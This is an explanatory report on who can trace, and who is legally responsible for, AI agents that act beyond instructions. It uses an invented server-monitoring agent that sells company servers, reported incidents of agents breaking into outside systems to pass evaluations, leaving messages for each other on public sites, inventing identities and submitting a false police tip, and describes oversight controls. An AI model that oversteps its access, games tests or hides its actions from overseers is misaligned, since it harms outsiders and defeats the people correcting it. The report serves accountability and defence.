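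Anyone who steals one of these simple tokens can use it in the same way. Jones also warns that if the login server doesn't check who is asking, a thief can trade one stolen token for others. OpenAI's shared login for its package server caused a milder version of the problem, because a record of the login didn't show which run had used it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that existing schemes attach an identity to a program, session or token but not to each tool call, and proposes checking every call.

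People can also lend their agents' IDs or buy things on someone else's behalf, which Chan and colleagues compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. They warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves. They think an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

A credential is also useless on a channel that doesn't require one. If the mail server refused writer's message to the newspaper, writer might find an internal relay that accepts mail without a login and send the message with no token attached. Investigators inside the company would then have to rely on process logs and transcripts, and those outside it would have to rely on canaries.

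*Law at the Speed of AI* describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, that lets agents hold their own credentials. This is useful when an agent works overnight and no user is there to log in. But an agent that can create keys may also be able to create identities. The agent in AISI's tests invented several people on GitHub, and in principle it could have given each of them a web address and a valid signature.

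A signature from such an agent lets a recipient recognise the agent next time, which is Meunier and Major's main aim. They acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another. Linking a key to a responsible person requires a third party that has checked the person's identity, such as the login service in South and colleagues' design.

### Privacy, and names disclosed only on cause

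Identifiers that link every action to a person would also make it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong. South and colleagues warn that a login service could track what someone's agent does across many websites and build a profile of the user. Chan and colleagues compare a long-lived agent's ID to a tracking cookie. They also worry that companies could use IDs to rank people and unfairly deny some people service, and that a list linking IDs to user accounts could leak or end up with an overreaching government. A whistleblower who uses an agent to contact a journalist would have good reason to avoid such a system.

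Supporters of identifiers can reply that an ID doesn't have to reveal a name to everyone who sees it. Chan and colleagues suggest it may be appropriate to show the user's identity only to government authorities. The agent can also use a different pseudonym with each website, which makes it harder for websites to compare their records. Some digital credentials let the holder prove one fact without disclosing the rest. Some of the formats Prasad and colleagues propose reveal only part of a delegation chain, or only the current agent.

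With a system like this, Shambaugh could have reported the ID of the agent that attacked him, and a court could have ordered the release of the operator's name. The operator would have remained anonymous to everybody else.

This protects users from the people and websites their agents deal with, but somebody still has to keep the names. Whoever keeps them can lose them, misuse them or face pressure to hand them over, and an authority that obtains a name can pass it on. The protection therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as sufficient cause. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, starting with agents that make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps with a limit on their number of requests. An agent that only reads public web pages could then do without an ID, while one that emails strangers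 would be among the first to need one.

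## Who is legally responsible for an act nobody ordered

If every agent carried a reliable identifier, a court would know whose agent had acted, but it would still have to decide what that person owed. The court may reach different answers on whose act it was, who was at fault, and who must pay or face punishment. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving despite having done nothing wrong.

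An invented case shows how this works for agents. Three weeks after emailing a supplier about failing disks, opsbot finds ten old servers that look unused. Its instructions are still to open tickets, but it emails a used-computer dealer and offers the servers at $300 each. The company is using them and never meant to sell. The dealer, expecting to resell the servers at $500 each, accepts by email, hires a van for $400, and finds on Friday that there is nothing to collect.

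### Whether the company made an offer

The main US rules on contracts made by software are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 9 of the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the other side can prove in any manner. What a person's software does counts as that person's act, so if a shop's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the shop has placed the order.

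Under section 14 of the Maine Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transaction Act*, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. A similar rule covers a program that deals with a person. The Act calls these programs "electronic agents", a term that predates AI agents.

The dealer could therefore use the mail log, the record of program starts and opsbot's transcript to show that the offer came from the company's own software. The company's best reply is that it used opsbot to check servers, not to make contracts. The rules suit ordering systems, whose owners want them to make contracts, but it is less clear how they apply to a program that starts selling things without being told to.

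The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that directly addresses unexpected actions by automated systems. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes these systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so a person has to be responsible for whatever they do.

The parties can agree in advance how to decide who a system's action is attributed to. If they haven't, article 7 attributes it to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't need to have known what the system was doing, and can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

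Most of these factors point to the company, which deployed opsbot and controlled its access. But the company can use the words "for that purpose" to make the same argument as before, and it gained nothing from the offer.

Attribution is also narrower under the Model Law than in an investigation. It starts from a system that somebody has already identified, and it doesn't determine who is liable.

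Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives a system's user some protection from surprises. It stops the dealer from relying on the offer only if the company could not reasonably have expected opsbot to make it and the dealer knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it.

The dealer's knowledge depends largely on the price. An offer of $300 for a server that resells at $500 is not suspicious, but an offer of $3 would be. The company's expectations depend on its history with opsbot, which had already written to a supplier although its job was to open tickets. The company can hardly claim that it could not have expected another unauthorised business email. Article 8 might therefore fail to protect it even if the price were $3, although the ordinary law of mistake still could.

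Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle such matters beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May. Such clauses can't help a dealer who gets an offer from a stranger.

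### Whose knowledge counts

A court may undo a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term such as the price. This rule is hard to apply when programs made the contract, because no person knew about the mistake at the time.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dealt with this problem in Quoine v B2C2. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, trading programs made trades in B2C2's favour at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

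Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the trades and ask whether they would have agreed. The majority rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a final check. Its test was whether the programmer, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only a party making a mistake would ever accept its price, and meant to take advantage of that. The majority found no such misconduct.

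The court also considered what people learned between the programming and the trades. Otherwise, somebody could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and claim they knew nothing when they wrote the code. Deliberately avoiding the truth also counts as knowledge.

The majority based this approach on deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input and generally do only what their programmer made them do. An AI agent can act in ways that nobody who worked on it expected. The people who trained opsbot's model presumably never thought about this company's servers, and the administrators who wrote its instructions were thinking about tickets. None of them had a view on the price for a court to examine. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from how they designed and deployed the system, but left the matter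 to judges.

The court's interest in knowledge gained later is easier to apply to agents. If an administrator reads opsbot's offer on Wednesday and says nothing, the company can no longer claim it was unaware of the offer when the dealer hired the van.

### Why the law of agency fits imperfectly

Lawyers have long used "agent" to mean a person who acts on another's behalf. A company has to honour a contract its sales manager makes with its authority. It may also have to honour one the manager had no authority to make, if the company gave the buyer good reason to think otherwise. The dealer could argue that an email from the company's own server creates the same impression of authority.

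The comparison fails when the agent has exceeded its authority and the company doesn't have to honour the contract. The buyer can then usually sue the sales manager. But opsbot has no money and isn't a legal person, so if a court excused the company for that reason, the dealer would have nobody to sue.

An employer's liability for careless employees is similarly hard to apply, because it normally depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one. Courts may still draw on these rules by analogy. Agency law also still applies to the people and companies involved with an AI agent, for example when one firm runs opsbot on behalf of another.

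### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

The dealer could instead claim that the company carelessly let opsbot mislead the dealer. Jake Moffatt won a similar claim against Air Canada. Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to had the correct rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused the discount.

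In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was inaccurate, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this led to a loss. The tribunal found all five and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 the tickets would have cost at the reduced fare.

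Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is the tribunal's summary, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own words.

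In a message to other lawyers, the law scholar Steve Hedley cautioned that the case was a low-level decision with fairly superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on how carefully a company has to test its chatbot.

The dealer would find it harder than Moffatt did to prove a duty of care, because Moffatt was a customer using the airline's service for answering questions, while the dealer was a stranger opsbot wrote to. The dealer would also recover less than in a contract claim.

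| Claim | Aim of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Put the dealer where it would be if the sale had gone ahead | $5,000 from resale − $3,000 for the servers, which the dealer never paid | $2,000 |
| Negligent misstatement | Put the dealer where it would be if the email had never arrived | Cost of the van | $400 |

(The contract award doesn't include an extra $400 for the van, because the dealer would have had to hire it anyway.)

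### Which party was careless

Someone harmed by an agent could bring a negligence claim against the operator, the model provider or the infrastructure owner. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), suggests that the developer is responsible for the model's basic safety and its ability to follow instructions, while the business that deploys it is responsible for the permissions and access it grants. In his account, liability moves back to the developer if it promised firm limits on behaviour and they failed because of a defect in the model.

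On this view the company is the obvious defendant in the server case. It let opsbot send email to outsiders when the job only required tickets, and apparently did nothing to stop this after the first incident. The model provider would be harder to hold liable unless it had promised that the model would stay within its instructions. If opsbot had sent the offer through another organisation's relay, the dealer might also argue that the relay's owner should have required a login, but the owner would have had little reason to expect this particular loss.

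The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 would lead to different arguments about carelessness. Mondaq distinguishes OpenAI's failure to contain its agents from Anthropic's configuration error and AISI's deliberate decision to allow internet access. A claimant might accuse OpenAI of weak isolation, Anthropic of not checking its setup, and AISI of supervising a known risk too loosely. If an agent breaks a platform's terms, as GitHub confirmed happened in AISI's case, the platform may find it simpler to claim breach of contract.

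Much of the argument would concern foreseeability. A claimant generally has to show that a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, though not the exact sequence of events. OpenAI would find it harder to call the attack on Hugging Face unforeseeable after the alerts of June 27 and July 5 than before them. Each incident also adds to general knowledge of the risks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Live Science that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had problems staying within scope and seeking authorisation in tests. A company that released a model after such a finding would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the resulting harm.

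In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison suggests a stricter rule than the one he describes. In much of the common-law world, the keeper of a wild animal has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, whereas negligence law would excuse a developer who had taken reasonable precautions.

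Causation may be simpler in court than in an investigation. If three interchangeable agents belong to the same company, it often doesn't matter which of them sent a confidential file, because that company is responsible for all three. The difficulty of identifying the sender returns if the agents belong to different companies.

### Product liability in the European Union

Some product liability claims require no proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that already required manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by defective products. The new Directive expressly covers software and AI, as Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes.

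Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure. The Directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

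The disclosure rule could be the most valuable part for someone harmed by an agent, since the defendant often has the transcripts that explain the agent's action.

However, the Directive would not help in most of the cases described so far. It covers damage to natural persons, and only from products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI never put its internal research model on the market. The Directive mainly covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and it does not cover money lost on a bargain, like the dealer's. A person whose agent destroyed their family photos would have a much better claim.

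### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and Baker Botts reports that it took effect on January 1, 2026.

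The section does not make anyone liable. The dealer would still have to prove that the company was careless, and the company could present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which the defence the bill bans had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's argument as an attempt to use it. The bill passed the Assembly by 70 votes to 1. Its opponents, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that they understood the aim but worried that courts might exclude all evidence about what an AI system did. In September 2025, the Senate amended the bill to clarify what evidence is permitted.

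Under these clarifications, the company can't argue that opsbot acted on its own, but it can use the same facts to argue that no careful company would have foreseen a server-monitoring agent selling the servers. Courts will have to draw a fine distinction between the two arguments. The ban may therefore matter most in preventing a defendant from shifting the blame to the AI as a separate wrongdoer.

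Federal law could move in the opposite direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. The Los Angeles Times article compares the likely fight to the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A broad exemption could defeat negligence claims even against careless developers.

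### Crime without a criminal

Prosecutors usually have to prove more than carelessness. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The agents' operators ran tests, but nobody has produced evidence that they told the agents to enter other organisations' systems.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies intended this. He also thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to the company. Criminal law differs most from contract law on intent. An agent's offer can count as its operator's even if the operator didn't know about it, but attributing the agent's act to the operator doesn't show that the operator had a guilty mind.

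Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks a case is more plausible against a company that tests its agents recklessly. One CFAA offence covers reckless damage, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have a clearer case against somebody who learned that an agent had broken into a system and deliberately let it continue.

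At a congressional hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the FBI should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, not those who lawfully created something that a criminal later altered. He described this as a question of resources, so it isn't an interpretation of the law. His distinction also doesn't cover the incidents that prompted the hearing, because no criminal had altered those models and nobody appears to have built them to commit crimes.

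Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more generally to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. A White House executive order, which cites the CFAA, directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally. When the Associated Press article was published, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the companies, but Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional one. The Medicare break-in also led to a parliamentary inquiry in Australia. Both inquiries can bring out facts, but they can't convict anyone or award damages.

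The CFAA raises a different problem when the operator wants the agent to enter. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. The customers had given permission but Amazon had not, and the dispute is over whether the customers' permission is enough. Intent is much easier to show here than in the testing incidents, because the agent is meant to enter the account. If the website's permission is always necessary, a user could make an agent's visit unlawful just by sending it to a site that has banned agents.

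### How the facts change the answer

Opsbot used its own company's mail server, so it did not break into anything. Its false offer may not be fraud either, because fraud requires someone who meant to deceive. The dealer may therefore have a good contract claim even though nobody committed a crime. Small changes to the facts produce quite different results.

| Change to the case | Contract | Negligence | Crime |
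|---|---|---|---|
| None | A good claim, if the rules on contract-making software cover opsbot | A possible claim, helped by the earlier email to the supplier | None |
| The price was $3 | A weak claim, because the dealer should have suspected a mistake | A weak claim, because relying on the offer was unreasonable | None |
| An administrator saw the offer and said nothing | A stronger claim, because the company knew | A stronger claim | Possibly the administrator, if they meant the dealer to be deceived |
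| An attacker hijacked opsbot with planted text | Uncertain, because the company's own software still made the offer | A claim if the company should have guarded against this | The attacker |
| A thief sent the offer with a stolen login | Probably none against the company | A claim only if the company guarded the login carelessly | The thief |

In the last two rows, the dealer receives the same email from the same server. UNCITRAL's guide lists outside interference among the events article 8 covers, so in a country that had enacted the article, the company would have to meet both of its conditions to avoid being bound by a hijacked agent's offer. If someone had used a stolen login instead, the company could argue that its automated system hadn't acted at all. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether opsbot's transcript has survived.

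### "Rogue" agents and the responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible only for what they can control, and to control a machine they need to know roughly what it will do. If an ordinary machine causes harm, either the operator misused it or the manufacturer built it badly. But a machine that learns from experience may do something that neither of them could have predicted. It would be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself can't be held responsible.

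Loris Degioanni of Sysdig told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always starts with something a person provides, such as a task, credentials or tools, and ends at the safeguards people put around it. In the same article, the attorney Joanna Smykowski doubted that a company could avoid responsibility by claiming the AI acted on its own.

Degioanni's point shows that people contributed to the act, but not that they were at fault. Suppose the company had limited opsbot to the ticket system, tested it thoroughly and watched its logs, and opsbot had still found a way to email the dealer. The company would have provided the task and the server, but it is hard to say what it should have done differently. A rule that depends on fault would leave the dealer without compensation, as Matthias's argument implies.

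Legislators can close this gap by choosing who pays. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what it produces, and EU product liability law treats manufacturers similarly. The objection is that a careful operator then pays as much as a careless one for the same accident, but a careful operator should have fewer accidents, and it chose to run the agent while the victim had no say. The gap is much harder to close in criminal law, because a rule about who compensates the victim doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment.

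The dispute over the word "rogue" is partly about legal responsibility. Montel objects that the word makes poor engineering sound like rebellion and gives companies a scapegoat. In his view, an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, in a way they didn't anticipate. He argues that developers would quickly build in firm limits if they and deployers faced strict liability, or if insurers refused to cover companies whose agents lacked such limits.

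Montel is right that the word suggests an independent culprit and that this benefits the company. His employer also sells security products, so it benefits if companies treat the problem as one of missing controls. His explanation works fairly well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. It works less well for ROME, because ROME's tasks didn't require cryptocurrency mining and nobody has shown that the mining improved its scores. A court can avoid this argument by asking what the operator knew, what access the operator gave the agent, and how the operator responded to the first warning.

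### When nobody can find the operator

A claimant can use these rules only if there is a defendant to sue. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh admitted what had happened, but a court can't order him to pay without knowing who he is. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform, the hosting company and the model provider hand over their account records. This could easily cost more than the dealer's $400 van. If the operator turns out to be a student with no assets, the claimant may win the case and still collect no money.

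The claimant may then turn to whoever is easiest to find, such as the model provider, which has money and a known address. But the provider may have had no way to distinguish this customer's model calls from millions of ordinary ones. Making providers pay whenever an operator can't be traced would encourage them to check their customers' identities, but it would also raise prices for every customer. It would do nothing about operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

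Under the EU Directive, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can turn to others in the supply chain, such as the importer. The Directive provides no similar alternative when the operator is missing. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some agent programs.

In many countries, a fund financed by motor insurers compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for AI agents would let victims claim without identifying the operator, though they would still have to show that an agent had caused their loss.

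## What owners of infrastructure can require, watch and report

A compensation fund would help people who can't find an agent's operator, but it would be better to have fewer untraceable agents. Infrastructure owners can do a lot about this before anyone agrees on identity standards, because they decide which programs run on their servers and where those programs may connect. The main measures form a sequence.

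| Step | Tracing failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of agents and their owners | An action leads to an account, but nobody knows which agents use it | Staff have to keep the register up to date |
| Give each run its own limited credential | The log shows only a shared login | Somebody has to issue and cancel many short-lived credentials |
| Allow only named outbound routes | The agent acts through a service whose records the owner can't see | Legitimate work stops until someone approves a new route |
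| Record actions where the agent can't change them | The agent alters or deletes the only record | Sensitive data sits in one more place |
| Name someone who may stop a run | The run continues, and later actions obscure the earlier ones | False alarms interrupt useful work |
| Tell those affected | The other party deletes its half of the evidence before anyone asks for it | The report may help someone sue |

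The ten principles from the Singapore meeting of May 2026 cover many of the same topics. They include least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task needs), auditability and interruptibility. The participants thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

The most detailed government guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also suit companies that use such agents. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. A September executive order told federal agencies to use the term, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance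 Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

### Agents whose owners have left

A register needs enough detail for an investigator to get from an account to a person. An invented entry might look like this:

```
agent:      stock-report
owner:      J. Ortiz, purchasing       deputy: M. Lind
runs on:    app3, Mondays at 06:00
accounts:   stockbot@example.org, model provider key 14
may reach:  stock database, mail server
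expires:    2027-01-15
```

If Ortiz leaves the company, Lind should see this on the personnel department's list of departures and either take over the agent or shut it down. Closing Ortiz's account won't stop the agent, because it sends mail as stockbot. If nobody acts, the agent stops on January 15, when its credentials expire.

If a company has 200 agents and their approvals expire after 90 days, it has to review about 16 a week, and the reviewers may start to approve everything without looking. Letting approvals last longer for agents that only read internal data would give reviewers more time for agents that can write to outsiders.

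Agents can keep running after the session or project they were started for ends. A subagent's credential should expire no later than its parent agent's, and an agent that a team sets up for a project needs an expiry date no later than the project's end.

The register contains only the agents that somebody declared. To find the rest, administrators can compare it with model providers' invoices, the list of applications that have access to mailboxes, and the scheduled jobs on each server. One check can reveal agents that another misses. For example, an agent that uses a downloaded model won't appear on any invoice, but it might still have a scheduled job on a server.

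### Limiting where an agent can connect

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies recommend routing all traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations. The gateway refuses connections to any other destination and records each attempt. These records can warn the owner before an agent has affected anyone outside.

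Opsbot, the server-checking agent in the disk example, needs to reach the ticket system, its model provider and a software update server. But an allowlist limited to those three destinations wouldn't have stopped its email to the supplier, because Opsbot gave the message to the mail server on the same machine, which has to be able to connect to almost anyone. An owner therefore has to look for permitted services that pass data on, such as mail servers, shared storage and the kind of package server that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

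Allowlists also work poorly for an agent whose task is to browse the web. A gateway could let the agent open pages but block it from submitting forms. However, the gateway would have to decrypt the agent's traffic, and some websites change something when a visitor opens a link. An instruction to the agent is an even weaker control because the agent may not follow it. ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on public websites, contrary to the instructions for their evaluation.

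### Stopping a run without losing the evidence

Someone on duty needs the authority to stop a run without asking the team that wants its results. When OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, the on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the same day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet.

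In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells controls for agents, recommends isolating the agent that has strayed. He compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. Isolation works if the agent has its own credentials and storage. If agents share a login or can leave each other messages, others may continue what the first one started, so the three agencies also recommend pausing similar agents.

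A shutdown can destroy evidence if the administrator simply kills the process or restarts the machine. A safer order is:

1. Suspend the run's processes. They stop acting, but their contents stay in memory.
2. Hold any mail the run has queued and block its outbound connections, in case another process carries on.
3. Cancel its credentials, including any that it passed to other agents.
4. Copy the transcript, job schedule, notes and logs to another machine, and ask the model provider to keep its records of the run.
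5. End the processes and disable anything that would restart them.
6. Check other agents that used the same accounts or read the same messages.

The agencies also want organisations to keep records of actions that the controls blocked. These records can show that an agent tried several other routes before it found one that worked, which a list of successful actions would not show. Before restarting, the organisation should test its monitors and shutdown controls, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

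### Rules for a mail server

The company that runs opsbot could prevent a repeat of the disk email with five rules.

First, every program has to log in before it sends mail. Opsbot and the backup script get separate accounts, and the administrators use a Postfix setting, `authorized_submit_users`, to stop opsbot's account from using the `sendmail` command. Printers and other devices that can't log in remain on a short list of network addresses, each with a named owner.

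The company also ties each login to one sender address. Postfix can enforce this for the envelope sender, but that check alone would have missed the disk email, because the envelope sender was correctly given as opsbot and the false address was in the From line. The company therefore also needs a mail filter that compares the From line with the login.

A third rule limits recipients and volume. Opsbot only needs to write to the ticket system and two administrators, so the server refuses its mail to anyone else. That restriction would have stopped the disk email and the later offer to the used-computer dealer. A limit of 30 messages a day would not have prevented these emails, but it would limit how much mail an agent stuck in a loop could send. In a major outage, opsbot might have good reason to send more than 30 alerts, so the server should hold the extra messages for a person to release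 instead of discarding them.

The fourth rule joins the process log to the queue ID. After the disk email, the administrators had to match the two logs by user ID and time. They can avoid this by sending opsbot's mail through a small submission program that runs under an account opsbot doesn't control. The program gets the ID of the calling process from the operating system, looks up the run it belongs to, and records both with the queue ID that the mail server returns:

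```
03:12:41 queue=4C81F2A03B login=opsbot pid=8841 run=r-5f19
```

This line would connect the email to a run even if the backup script had sent mail in the same second.

The last rule covers messages of unknown origin, such as one with no matching process. Postfix has a hold queue, where a message stays until an administrator releases it. The company might give the administrator on duty four hours to find the sender. If the administrator can't, the server keeps a copy of the message with the logs and doesn't send it. If the company sends 20,000 messages a day and 0.1% are of unknown origin, the administrator has 20 to check. At six minutes each, that takes two hours a day, so the rule is only practical once the other four rules have made such messages rare.

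If a message of unknown origin has gone out, the company should tell the recipient that it can't confirm who sent the message and ask them not to act on it. A quick warning might have saved the dealer the $400 van.

These rules don't cover mail that an application sends from inside Microsoft 365, so the company has to set separate limits on which mailboxes each application can use.

### Two incidents found late

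The Australian government and the Philadelphia police learned from an AI company that its agent had misused their websites. Both found out nearly three months after the event.

An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal on June 18. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems with individual claims and payments, according to Live Science. The agent also accessed three other government systems. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the government on September 10. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the wait between discovery and notice at a month and reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

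On July 18, an Anthropic agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

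| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Action | June 18 | July 18 |
| Discovery by the AI company | August | September 28 |
| Notice to those affected | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time from action to discovery | 44 to 74 days | 72 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | 10 to 40 days | 9 days |
| Total | 84 days | 81 days |

If OpenAI's wait was exactly a month, the break-in went undiscovered for about 54 days. Detection therefore took longer than notification in both cases, and eight times as long in the Philadelphia case. Rules that only require prompt notice after discovery would do little to speed up detection.

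The police would have had great difficulty tracing the tip themselves, because the agent left the name and contact fields blank and the tip reads like one from an ordinary witness. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If the site had forwarded it, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The police could still find the tip in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. Many Linux servers keep mail logs for only about four weeks by default, so an organisation with those settings would have lost its record well before the notice arrived. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, recommends setting retention periods with such delays in mind. Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May,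 so a 90-day retention period would cover the Medicare and Philadelphia cases but not that one.

Organisations can also make themselves easier to notify by publishing a contact for security reports in a standard website file, `security.txt`. Anthropic identified three earlier break-ins on July 24 and notified the affected organisations three days later, but its account suggests it reached only two of them.

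### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic disclosed the false tip to police on October 9 in a report on four types of unintended action by its models. The types include exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms the model shouldn't have, and bypassing restrictions to reach public data, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

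The forms included 20 applications for US visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and the other 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the department on October 8. The department therefore heard about the first application at least 130 days after the model submitted it.

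Anthropic classifies most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. (In computer security, the word usually refers to ways of keeping access to a system.) The visa applications fit this description well, but the murder tip fits it less well because no available account of it mentions an obstacle that the model was trying to get around.

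The instructions for the Philadelphia task told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences, but they didn't expressly rule out submitting forms, as reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports from Anthropic's post. On the scale of origin used for OpenClaw, an investigator could class the tip as the agent's own initiative, arguing that a false statement to the police was obviously destructive, or as an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, arguing that the instructions failed to cover it.

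Anthropic considers these cases less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had little real-world impact. It has restricted some internet access during testing, changed its training, and built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically. It didn't name the outside organisations, partly because some had asked it not to. The public knows about the murder tip and the visa applications in detail because the police and the State Department confirmed them.

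### Who has to be told, and by when

OpenAI told ITPro in September that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour across training, evaluation and deployment. It said it was developing a framework and planned to share it soon. Governments have started to set rules, but it is unclear whether these would have applied to either the Medicare or the Philadelphia incident.

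| Source of the rule | Deadline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same definition |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Covers only "serious incidents" |
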